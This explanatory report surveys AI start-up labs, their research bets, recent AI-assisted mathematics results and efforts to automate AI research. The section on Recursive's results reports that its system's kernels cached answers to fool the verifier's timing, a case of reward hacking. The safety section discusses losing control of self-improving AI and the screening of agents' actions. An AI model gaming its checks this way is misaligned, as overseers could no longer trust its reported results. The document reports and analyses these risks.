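David Silver thinks that learning from human text limits what language models can do. In a note quoted by Daily AI Bites, he wrote that they can remix existing knowledge but "cannot discover something genuinely new". His lab, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build an agent that learns only from the results of its own actions. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe this approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." They wrote the piece for the venture firm Sequoia, which has invested in the lab.

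The mathematics is closer to language-model training than this suggests. Write θ for the parameters and η for the size of each adjustment. The simplest version of each method makes these changes:

- language model: θ ← θ + η × ∇ log p(the token a person wrote)
- reinforcement learning: θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × ∇ log p(the action the agent took)

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which the probability rises fastest. R is the reward, and b is the average reward the agent gets. Suppose a Go program wins half its games, so b is 0.5. If it wins a game, R is 1, and the update makes every move it played slightly more likely. If it loses, R is 0, and the moves it played become less likely. Some bad moves get credit for a win, but over millions of games these errors mostly cancel out.

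The best-known success of learning without human examples came in 2017, before the company existed. Silver's team at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go, starting from random moves and using a more elaborate method that also searched ahead. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Go is unusually easy to learn by trial and error. Even a game between two random players produces a winner, so a program has something to learn from in its first game. An agent that writes mathematical proofs by choosing at random among 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular ten-token proof, so it would almost certainly never earn its first reward. A language model has a huge advantage here because it has already been trained on many proofs. Ineffable needs environments that give a beginner small rewards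 early on and can still teach an expert. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund that backs the lab, hopes the lab's agents will learn continuously and "push the frontiers of science and technology", but nobody has built such an environment for science.

The reward also has to be accurate, and Joshi and colleagues point out that in most fields it isn't. A laboratory can measure whether a molecule binds to its target, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a legal strategy is good. An agent that learns from a poor score will learn to raise the score, even if its work doesn't improve.

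Radical Ventures puts Reflection in the same group. Like the large labs, Reflection trains large language models first and applies reinforcement learning afterwards, so it uses the human text that Silver wants to do without. The disagreement is therefore about Ineffable's decision to skip the first stage, and the evidence for that decision comes mostly from games.

### Continual learning

A language model's parameters stay fixed after release, so it doesn't learn on the job over several months the way a new employee does. Core Automation and Adaption Labs want models that keep updating their parameters as they work.

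It is easy to keep training a model. The difficulty is that it forgets. Take a toy model with two parameters, a and b:

- The old task works perfectly when a = 2. Its loss is (a − 2)².
- The new task works perfectly when a + b = 10. Its loss is (a + b − 10)².
- After the old training, a = 2 and b = 0.

Ordinary training on the new task raises both parameters equally, until a = 6 and b = 4. The model can now do the new task, but its loss on the old one has risen from 0 to 16. Setting a = 2 and b = 8 would have done both tasks perfectly, but training missed this solution because the new data included nothing about the old task.

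Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix old training data with the new. Another is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers proposed in the 2010s. It adds a penalty for changing the parameters that earlier tasks depend on:

loss = new task's loss + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on parameter i. In the toy model, F is large for a and zero for b, so training leaves a unchanged and moves b to 8. A real model's parameters are harder to divide this way, because there are billions of them, most serve many purposes, and the "old task" is everything the model could do before. The penalty has to be strong enough to prevent forgetting but weak enough that the model can still learn.

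A model can also keep notes while its parameters stay fixed, which takes less compute than updating them. Joshi and colleagues describe Factory AI's coding product as continual learning, although it works by saving reusable skills to a library. This approach is a serious competitor to updating the parameters because notes are easy to read, correct and delete.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robotics company Galbot's team, gives some idea of how far notes can take a language model. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots using written guidance from earlier attempts, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. On a disk-stacking task with two robot hands, Astra and a trained control program together succeeded in five of ten trials. On an obstacle course for a simulated walking robot, Astra became steadier and got further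 over five attempts, but it never reached the end. Five attempts are very few, but the difference between the tasks is plausible, because some physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to put into words. If continual learning has an advantage over notes, it is probably in skills like these.

### Text diffusion

An ordinary language model must generate tokens one at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model's parameters. On each pass, the chips have to read the whole model from memory, and they spend much of their time waiting for the data.

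Inception uses diffusion, the family of methods behind most image generators, to write many tokens at once. A common way to train such a model is to hide words instead of adding noise:

1. A program picks a random fraction t, say 40 percent, and hides that share of the tokens in a passage.
2. The model guesses all the hidden tokens from the ones it can see.
3. Training reduces −log p(hidden token | visible tokens), added up over the hidden tokens and divided by t.

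This is nearly the same loss as before, except that the model uses the text on both sides of each hidden token. To generate text, the model starts with a passage in which every token is hidden. It predicts them all, keeps the predictions it rates most probable, and repeats the process for the rest. If 1,000 tokens take 50 rounds, the model makes 50 passes instead of 1,000, but each pass involves more arithmetic, so the speedup is less than twentyfold.

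In 2025, Inception reported that its small coding model, Mercury Coder Mini, produced 1,109 tokens a second on H100 chips, up to ten times as fast as speed-optimised models of similar quality. Those models are now long out of date. Quality can also suffer when the model fills two gaps in the same round, because it chooses each word independently of the other. It may write "New Angeles" where either "New York" or "Los Angeles" would have been fine. More rounds reduce such errors but use up the time saved.

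Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* discusses why the big labs are unlikely to pursue this direction, given how productive their present methods are. That may be true of their main models, but Google showed an experimental text-diffusion model in 2025, so at least one large lab knows how to build them. Speed also differs from the other limits. A faster model is cheaper to use and can try more ideas in an hour, but diffusion by itself doesn't teach it anything new.

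### Energy-based models

Each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. LeCun has argued in his talks that if each token has an independent chance e of being a fatal error, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 5,000-token answer has a 0.7 percent chance of being right.

Logical Intelligence works on models that judge a whole answer at once. An energy-based model takes a problem x and a complete candidate answer y and returns a single number, E(x, y), which is low when the answer fits the problem. In a sudoku, for example, a completed grid with two sevens in the same row should have a higher energy than a correct one. One way to train such a model is to show it a right and a wrong answer together:

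loss = max(0, m + E(x, right answer) − E(x, wrong answer))

The loss reaches zero once the right answer's energy is lower by at least the margin m. To solve a new problem, a program starts with a rough answer and keeps changing it in whatever direction lowers the energy:

y ← y − η × ∇E(x, y)

The program can revise any part of the answer at any time, while an ordinary language model can only add to what it has written. But training requires wrong answers that are nearly right, because the model learns little from obviously wrong ones. The search can also settle on a wrong answer because all similar answers are worse.

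The clearest numbers come from robotics, where *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of choosing a robot arm's actions with a JEPA world model. One measured the distance between the predicted state and the goal, as the planners described above do, and the other used a learned energy. Over five tasks with 20 trials each, the arm succeeded 85 times with the energy and 60 times with the distance. With typed instructions instead of a goal picture, it succeeded 94 times. The program also detected when a task was finished, because the energy of doing nothing stopped changing, and this let the arm complete 11 of 15 chains of four instructions.

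That is a large difference, measured on one arm and five tasks. It supports using energy to choose between plans, but it doesn't test the larger claim, reported by Radical Ventures, that writing token by token is "structurally unsuited" to problems whose answers must be verifiably correct.

### What Flapping Airplanes works on

Radical Ventures also lists Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models, but the founders define the lab by a problem rather than a method. Its profile on startups.gallery, *Flapping Airplanes*, calls it a research lab "devoted to solving the data efficiency problem". Aidan Smith and Asher Spector said much the same in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026). They could still use energy-based models if those turn out to help.

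Models need far more text to learn from than people do. The lab estimates that an adult has come across a few billion tokens at most. If the figure is 3 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used about 3,300 times as much text.

The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. LeCun would say this is why a system needs richer data than text. Flapping Airplanes is trying to develop a better way of learning, partly inspired by the brain. If LeCun is right, a new training method for text alone may never close the gap between models and people.

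Smith suspects that data-efficient models won't be cheaper to use and could even be larger than today's, as the human brain is. The commercial argument for them is that they could be useful where data is scarce. A company with a few thousand documents about its own machines can't train a useful model on them today, but perhaps could with a data-efficient method.

### Is scaling running out?

These efforts rest on the belief that larger versions of current models won't be enough. "The next leap won't come from a bigger cluster," GV wrote when it invested in Flapping Airplanes. Joshi and colleagues argue that each extra dollar spent on pre-training improves models less than the one before. They also argue that training runs longer than nine months will stop making sense around 2027, and that by then data per active parameter will have grown about threefold a year for five years. GV and Joshi's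 firm both invest in neolabs, so they have an interest in this being true.

Not every neolab shares the belief. World Labs found that each increase in training compute gave Atlas new abilities, and it expects this to continue. Researchers at Meta, LeCun's former employer, have found the same for JEPA. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute C increased:

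error = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results, and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve object-handling tasks. On a real robot arm, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

By the standards of language models, 10²² operations is very little. One H100 could perform them in about 7,000 hours, which would cost roughly $19,000 at October's rental price. World models may therefore improve a lot just from more money and data. This is encouraging for AMI, but it also suggests that AMI's approach is to scale a different kind of model rather than to find an alternative to scaling.

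The late-2026 results in mathematics are the hardest evidence for the sceptics to explain. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude tried in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant points obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs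 the next day.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting n switches to on or off so that a list of conditions holds. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that for any method, the exponent must grow in proportion to n. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly.

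Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, cautions against giving AI all the credit. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That fairly describes how the collaboration began, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In the 3-SAT case, according to Anthropic, its model found the core algorithm without human input. Marcus also called the Riemann proof inelegant because of its length. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first.

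These results bear most directly on Silver's claim that models trained on human text can't discover anything new. That claim is very hard to maintain now that one such model has refuted a hypothesis most experts believed. Silver could answer that the large labs got these results by adding the reinforcement learning he has always recommended, and he may be partly right. But they added it to a model already trained on the human literature, and Ineffable wants to leave that training out.

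LeCun's formula for accumulating errors also predicts poorly. If Claude made a fatal error in only one line of Lean per million, the chance of 17 million correct lines in a row would be about 1 in 24 million. The formula fails because it assumes that nobody corrects errors, but a checking program rejects a faulty line and the model tries again. A model that writes token by token can therefore produce a verified answer if something outside it checks the work. This weakens the argument for energy-based models in mathematics and programming, where such checkers exist, but leaves it mostly intact elsewhere.

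The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the limit on what current models can learn is close to the one Joshi and colleagues describe for reinforcement learning, which separates fields with a trustworthy check from fields without one. A proof doesn't show how well the same model would judge a business plan.

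The evidence that language models struggle with the physical world is mixed. The Galbot Team tested GPT-6 Astra on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, mostly picking things up and placing them. It succeeded in 98 percent of trials by issuing commands directly, while three specialised robot models managed 34 to 36 percent. More recent models from the large labs also do well. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87 percent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, according to FutureSearch. These results are strong evidence against the view that a model trained largely on text could never control a robot.

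But Astra was poor at anything that depends on fast, precise contact. With robot hands, it scored 16.6 out of 100 on its own, against 44.2 for a program trained on the tasks. It was also slow. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, at about 40 seconds each, so the simulation was paused for nearly three hours in total. The energy-based planner for the robot arm took 1.2 seconds per plan on a chip made for gaming computers. The two systems did different tasks, but a 40-second delay is too long for a robot that has to react quickly, for example to catch a falling cup.

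French Tech Journal reports that LeCun and Marcus have since said they meant a "pure LLM" when they described the limits of language models. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because the leading models also learn from images and reinforcement learning, but it is less useful to an investor, because no large lab relies on a pure language model any more. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, already calls world models and language models "complementary". FutureSearch gives AMI a 15 percent chance of publicly beating the best language-model systems on a recognised test before 2028.

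Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the recent progress came from each of three sources: larger models, reinforcement learning, and letting models work on a problem for longer. Joshi and colleagues could be right that pre-training brings less improvement per dollar, even while the models as a whole improve faster than ever. But the events of 2026 are evidence against any neolab's claim to investors that progress is about to stop.

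The criticisms of how models learn hold up better. Claude had been trained on far more mathematics than Alpöge had read before they started work, so the proof isn't evidence that models can learn from little data. Finding it also didn't change Claude's parameters. Anthropic can train a later model on the proof, but the model that helped find it will have no memory of doing so in its next conversation unless someone gives it notes. Flapping Airplanes, Core Automation and Adaption Labs are working on limits that the large labs have so far got around with more data and longer notes. That has been enough in mathematics, because there is plenty of text to train on and a computer can generate endless practice problems. It works much less well for a factory with a one-of-a-kind machine and a few hundred pages of records.

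## How do neolabs plan to automate AI research and science?

Some neolabs want AI systems to find better models, materials or drugs by running experiments the way researchers do now, and don't bet on any particular kind of model. Discovery Loop, Recursive and Mirendil have raised about $3 billion between them for this.

### The research loop

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. An AI system can enter it by repeating five steps:

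1. It reads the fastest training program so far and its notes on earlier attempts, and proposes a change, such as larger parameter adjustments early in training.
2. It writes the change into the program.
3. It runs the program on a machine with eight AI chips.
4. A separate program, the verifier, checks that the trained model meets the standard and measures how long the training took.
5. If the time has fallen, the system keeps the change. It notes the result either way and starts again.

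Recursive uses nearly the same terms to describe its own system in a press release from its cloud provider, Amazon (2026). A run takes less than 80 seconds, so one machine can test roughly 1,000 changes a day.

### What the verifier can check

The loop works best where a computer can check the result quickly and reliably, as it can with code for AI chips. A kernel is a short program that does one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A verifier can time a new kernel on random inputs and compare its answers with those of a slow program known to be correct. This takes seconds and needs no human judgment.

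Even this check can fail. Recursive's system ran into cheating on all three benchmarks it tried, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. Some kernels saved their answers and returned the saved copy later. If a verifier times a kernel twice on the same input, that looks like an enormous speedup, and the loop keeps the trick and builds on it. Recursive responded with stricter automatic checks, which it keeps revising with help from AI and people. It will probably have to continue, since a system that gets better at finding improvements also gets better at finding loopholes.

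Automated materials science needs a physical laboratory to check its results. Periodic Labs is looking for new superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. A computer can estimate whether a compound will superconduct, but only a measurement can confirm it. A robot has to mix powders, heat them, X-ray the product to see which crystal has formed, then cool it and measure its resistance. If each sample spends two days in a furnace, a laboratory would need about 2,000 furnaces to match the daily output of one machine in the speedrun.

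Automated labs can also misinterpret their results. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reexamined its X-ray data and argued that none of the compounds was new. They attributed the error partly to unreliable automatic analysis. Better robots would not have fixed this problem, which lay in how the lab verified its results.

One commercial advantage of slow experiments is that competitors can't easily copy the data. Periodic plans to record failed trials as well as successes, according to Particle.news' *Periodic Labs Launches With $300 Million Seed to Build AI Scientists*. Scientific journals publish few failures, so a model trained on published papers learns little about what doesn't work.

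### Degrees of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and the successor then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this definition and adds that no system can do it yet. Companies and investors often use the term for much less:

| Degree | What the AI does | What people still do | Example |
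|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Writes pieces of code | Design and run the experiments | Chatbots at Anthropic from 2023 |
| Execution | Runs experiments towards a fixed goal | Choose the goal and the measure | Claude speeding up a training program |
| Running a project | Chooses hypotheses and experiments | Choose the problem and how to score it | Anthropic's supervision project, April 2026 |
| Full recursion | Designs and trains its successor | Oversee the process, at most | None |

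Claude is already very good at execution. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so it is weak evidence of how much faster a real training run would become.

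In the supervision project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two people work perhaps 80 hours in a week, so the agents had about ten times as many hours. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, but they designed every experiment themselves.

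Choosing what to try is harder for AI models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked Claude models for a better next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic's models are useful when a researcher has gone wrong, but they don't yet have better judgement than a good researcher who is choosing well.

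### Whether gains grow or shrink

Self-improvement speeds up only if better AI helps research more than the remaining problems get harder. A simple model is

next round's gain = this round's gain × (speedup from better AI ÷ increase in difficulty)

Suppose that all rounds take the same time, the first one improves a system by 10 points, and each new system makes research 1.3 times as fast as the last. The outcome then depends on how quickly the easy ideas run out:

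| Increase in difficulty per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 13.8 | 20.6 |
| 1.5 times | 10 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The gains keep growing with the lower increase in difficulty, but with the higher one, the system never improves by more than 75 points in total, however many rounds it goes through.

The speedup probably won't stay at 1.3, because AI doesn't speed up every part of research equally. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs. If AI does the other half 4 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of the original time, so it is 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, since Claude now writes code faster than people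 can review it.

That example is a bit too pessimistic, because a better researcher also wastes fewer training runs. A gentler formula, with the supply of compute held fixed, is

overall speed = (researcher speed)ᵃ

where a is between 0 and 1. Informed people disagree widely about a. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, guessed in July that progress would double when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5, and estimates that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project would put it at about 8. Redwood also quotes Anthropic as saying that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40. None of them used this formula, but it makes their estimates comparable:

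| Estimate | Researcher speed needed to double progress | Implied a | Overall speed if researchers are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 0.55 | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

The last column uses 4 because that was the median answer when Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

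Better evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

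The number is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it had expected much less acceleration. It is hard to doubt that AI has produced at least a modest speedup, and a doubling is plausible.

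In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. In the simple model's terms, AI's help has recently grown faster than the difficulty at one company, but nobody knows whether that will continue. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

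### What the neolabs plan and have shown

Recursive has published the clearest results. It came out of stealth in May with $650 million, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). The following month, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported new records on three benchmarks:

- **NanoGPT Speedrun:** The system cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
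- **NanoChat:** It trained a better small language model on a fixed compute budget. The new method reaches the old record's quality 1.3 times as fast.
- **SOL-ExecBench:** Its kernels scored 0.754 on average, where 1 is the hardware's theoretical limit, and closed about 18 percent of the remaining gap.

Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, says the system can "outperform years of human optimization". That is a generous description of the speedrun, where volunteers had already cut the time 34-fold from 45 minutes and the system then cut the remaining time by less than 3 percent. The last seconds are the hardest to save, though, and the NanoChat result is more substantial. Nobody has shown that these improvements carry over to models thousands of times larger, but Recursive has made the outputs of its runs public, so others can test whether they do.

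Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's company, has the broadest plan. Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* describes systems that run thousands of experiments in parallel, while human researchers mostly run them one after another. The company will start with machine-learning research, where it can be the first to use its own systems. In the launch announcement he published with Jacobs, Dean says the approach could later help with parts of nearly all 14 "Grand Challenges" chosen by the US National Academy of Engineering. Starting with machine learning makes sense because results there can be checked fastest. But success there would be weak evidence that the approach will work for most of the Grand Challenges, where a test may require a power plant or a patient.

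The founders of Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company from Recursive, hope AI will design better chips, which will then train better AI. The founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, previously led Google's work on AlphaChip, a system that learned to arrange the components of a chip. A simulator can check a layout's wiring and timing in hours, but manufacturing the chip takes months, which slows the loop. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips, although other chip-design researchers dispute that these layouts are better than those produced by existing tools.

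Mirendil's system is harder to judge from outside. The company raised a $200 million seed round at a $1 billion valuation, but that doesn't show what the system can do.

Noeri uses "self-improving" in a more modest sense. According to Dina, its AI analyzes a company's data and workflows, then changes the instructions, the tools, or the choice of model for each step. It retrains models only where that is worthwhile. The founders say their small model, which had learned to use other models, beat GPT-5 on a task from a Stanford immunology team. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so this result doesn't show how Noeri compares with current models. Part of the $110 million Noeri raised in November is meant to fund work with scientists on molecules and proteins.

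Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are building physical laboratories. Periodic was founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on materials research at Google DeepMind, and Liam Fedus, who worked on model research at OpenAI. Lila covers biology and chemistry as well as materials. Both companies must pay for robots and chemicals in addition to chips, so Periodic's $300 million and Lila's $435 million buy less computing than they would at a software lab.

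### What a small lab can add

Anthropic does the same work on a much larger scale. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that Claude collaborated on more than 90 percent of the research but wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate, but the increase fits METR's findings.

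A lab with a few dozen employees would probably struggle to compete with that directly. Recursive has committed to spend $410 million with Amazon over several years, 63 percent of what it raised in May. The large labs also have unreleased models that are better than anything a neolab can rent. Anthropic argues that progress in large-scale research now depends mostly on tools and resources, which would put labs with less of both at a disadvantage.

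The large AI labs are moving into laboratory science too. In April, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company that builds AI tools for drug development, for about $400 million in Anthropic shares, according to R&D World.

A small lab's best chance is probably to do something the large ones don't. Periodic can own experimental data that nobody else has. Noeri can combine models from competing companies, which Anthropic has little reason to do. A neolab can also look for an architecture to replace the transformer while the large labs use their agents to refine it. Anthropic concedes that such ideas come years apart and that progress could stall without one.

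Small labs can also publish. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers. By contrast, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 public runs in which 18 leading models worked on a version of the speedrun, each for up to eight days on eight chips. The runs used at most 235,000 chip-hours, or about $640,000 at October's price for an H100, which a small lab can afford. Prime Intellect, another company in Radical Ventures' portfolio, doubts that methods from such a contest would necessarily work in real training, but the experiment is still useful.

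### The safety objection

Critics think automating AI research is the most dangerous thing an AI company can do. People would have less time to notice problems, and AI would increasingly build the systems they were checking. Anthropic itself warns that the rare cases of misbehaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that full automation in 2027 would probably kill everyone.

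Today's systems are far from that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The cheating on Recursive's benchmarks is a small, harmless case of what worries the critics. The system pursued the score instead of the goal behind it, and people noticed because they could inspect the code. They would find it much harder to notice that a new model had slightly worse values than its predecessor, because speed can be measured with a clock and no comparable verifier exists for values.

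The neolabs answer this objection in different ways. Noeri has a person read an explanation of every change before approving it. This is a safeguard at Noeri's present scale, but Anthropic's experience with code review suggests that approvals will either slow the system down or become a formality. Recursive says it is building AI that experiments on "how to safely improve itself", and its founders have worked on automated red-teaming, in which one AI system attacks another to find its flaws. Recursive doesn't explain in its announcement with Amazon what "safely" would require. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, but Radical Ventures advertises that Discovery Loop's systems will work "without human intervention", which is what critics object to. Periodic and Lila have the easiest answer, because a loop that improves superconductors doesn't produce a more capable AI researcher.

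Anthropic says it screens each action before its agents can take it. In August, it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. It also says it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Such a pause would be harder to arrange if more labs did this research, because every lab near the frontier would have to agree to it and accept inspections. Most neolabs currently have too little compute to reach the frontier, but their research could reduce the amount they need. Ten improvements the size of Recursive's NanoChat result, if they all worked at full scale, would cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of about 14. Smaller training runs would also be easier to hide.

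## What have neolabs released so far?

Fewer than 35 percent of the labs on The Economist's list had anything to sell. The table compares individual neolabs. "First release" means the first thing outsiders could use or, if there was none, the first results the lab showed.

| Lab | Founded | First release | Months taken | Type | Known revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 | Open-weight model | About $400 million a year |
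| World Labs | Early 2024 | Marble, November 2025 | About 20 | Paid product | None disclosed |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Asimov, July 2025 | 16 | Coding agent | None disclosed |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None | – | – | None disclosed |
| Accelerated Understanding | By late 2024 | Physics model, August 2026 | 20 or more | Demonstration | None disclosed |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Tinker, October 2025 | 8 | Paid product | Over $100 million a year |
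| Flapping Airplanes | 2025 | None | – | – | None |
| AMI | Late 2025 | Research in 2026 | Under 12 | Papers | None disclosed |
| Recursive | Early 2026 | Benchmark records, June 2026 | 5 | Results and outputs of its runs | None disclosed |

The figure for Thinking Machines comes from an unnamed source. Safe Superintelligence has gone 30 months without a release and, as 卜 notes, has published almost none of its research.

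### Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started in December 2015 and released a free toolkit for testing AI programs about four months later. It didn't sell access to a model until June 2020, four and a half years after it started. Anthropic started in early 2021 and opened Claude to customers in March 2023, a little over two years later. Thinking Machines and Reflection both released a product in less time than Anthropic. Thinking Machines took 17 months to release its first model of its own, and Reflection took 31, longer than Anthropic.

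How long a lab takes to release something depends on its choices as well as its ability. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back. Today's labs have much more published work to start from, which should make a first model easier to build than it was in 2021.

### What a release can prove

A paper explains a method and reports results, but readers have to trust those results until someone repeats the work. A demonstration shows that a system worked at least once, on a task the lab chose.

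Published code and weights let outsiders run their own tests. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. With weights alone, researchers can measure how good a model is, but they can't repeat the training to find out why.

A product that customers find worth paying for may still show nothing about the lab's research. Reflection's first product, Asimov, answered questions about a company's software and, according to FutureSearch, ran on other companies' models. Tinker also offered only other developers' models for its first nine months.

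### The distance to the best models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score and counting the days back to when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index of model ability, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

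Moonshot, founded in 2023, might count as a neolab under a broad definition. If it does, a neolab makes the world's best open-weight model. But the American neolabs' models are further behind the leading models than Amazon's are.

### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. Companies can do this themselves, but a large model doesn't fit on one chip, and spreading the training over many chips takes specialist engineers. Tinker, which Contrary Research describes as a managed fine-tuning platform, handles that part:

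1. The customer picks an open-weight model and writes a short training program that runs on an ordinary computer.
2. The program sends Tinker a batch of examples, such as questions with good answers.
3. Tinker's chips run the model on the batch, measure the error and calculate how to reduce it.
4. The program tells Tinker to apply the adjustment, then sends the next batch.
5. The customer tests the adapted model and saves it.

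Tinker leaves the model's original parameters alone. It uses a method called low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to each large one:

adapted table = W + B × A

Inkling, the lab's own model, has layers 6,144 numbers wide, according to Raschka. A square table W of that width holds about 37.7 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, training adjusts about 393,000 numbers, or 1 percent as many as W holds. Several customers can share one copy of the model, each with their own B and A, which makes the service cheaper to run.

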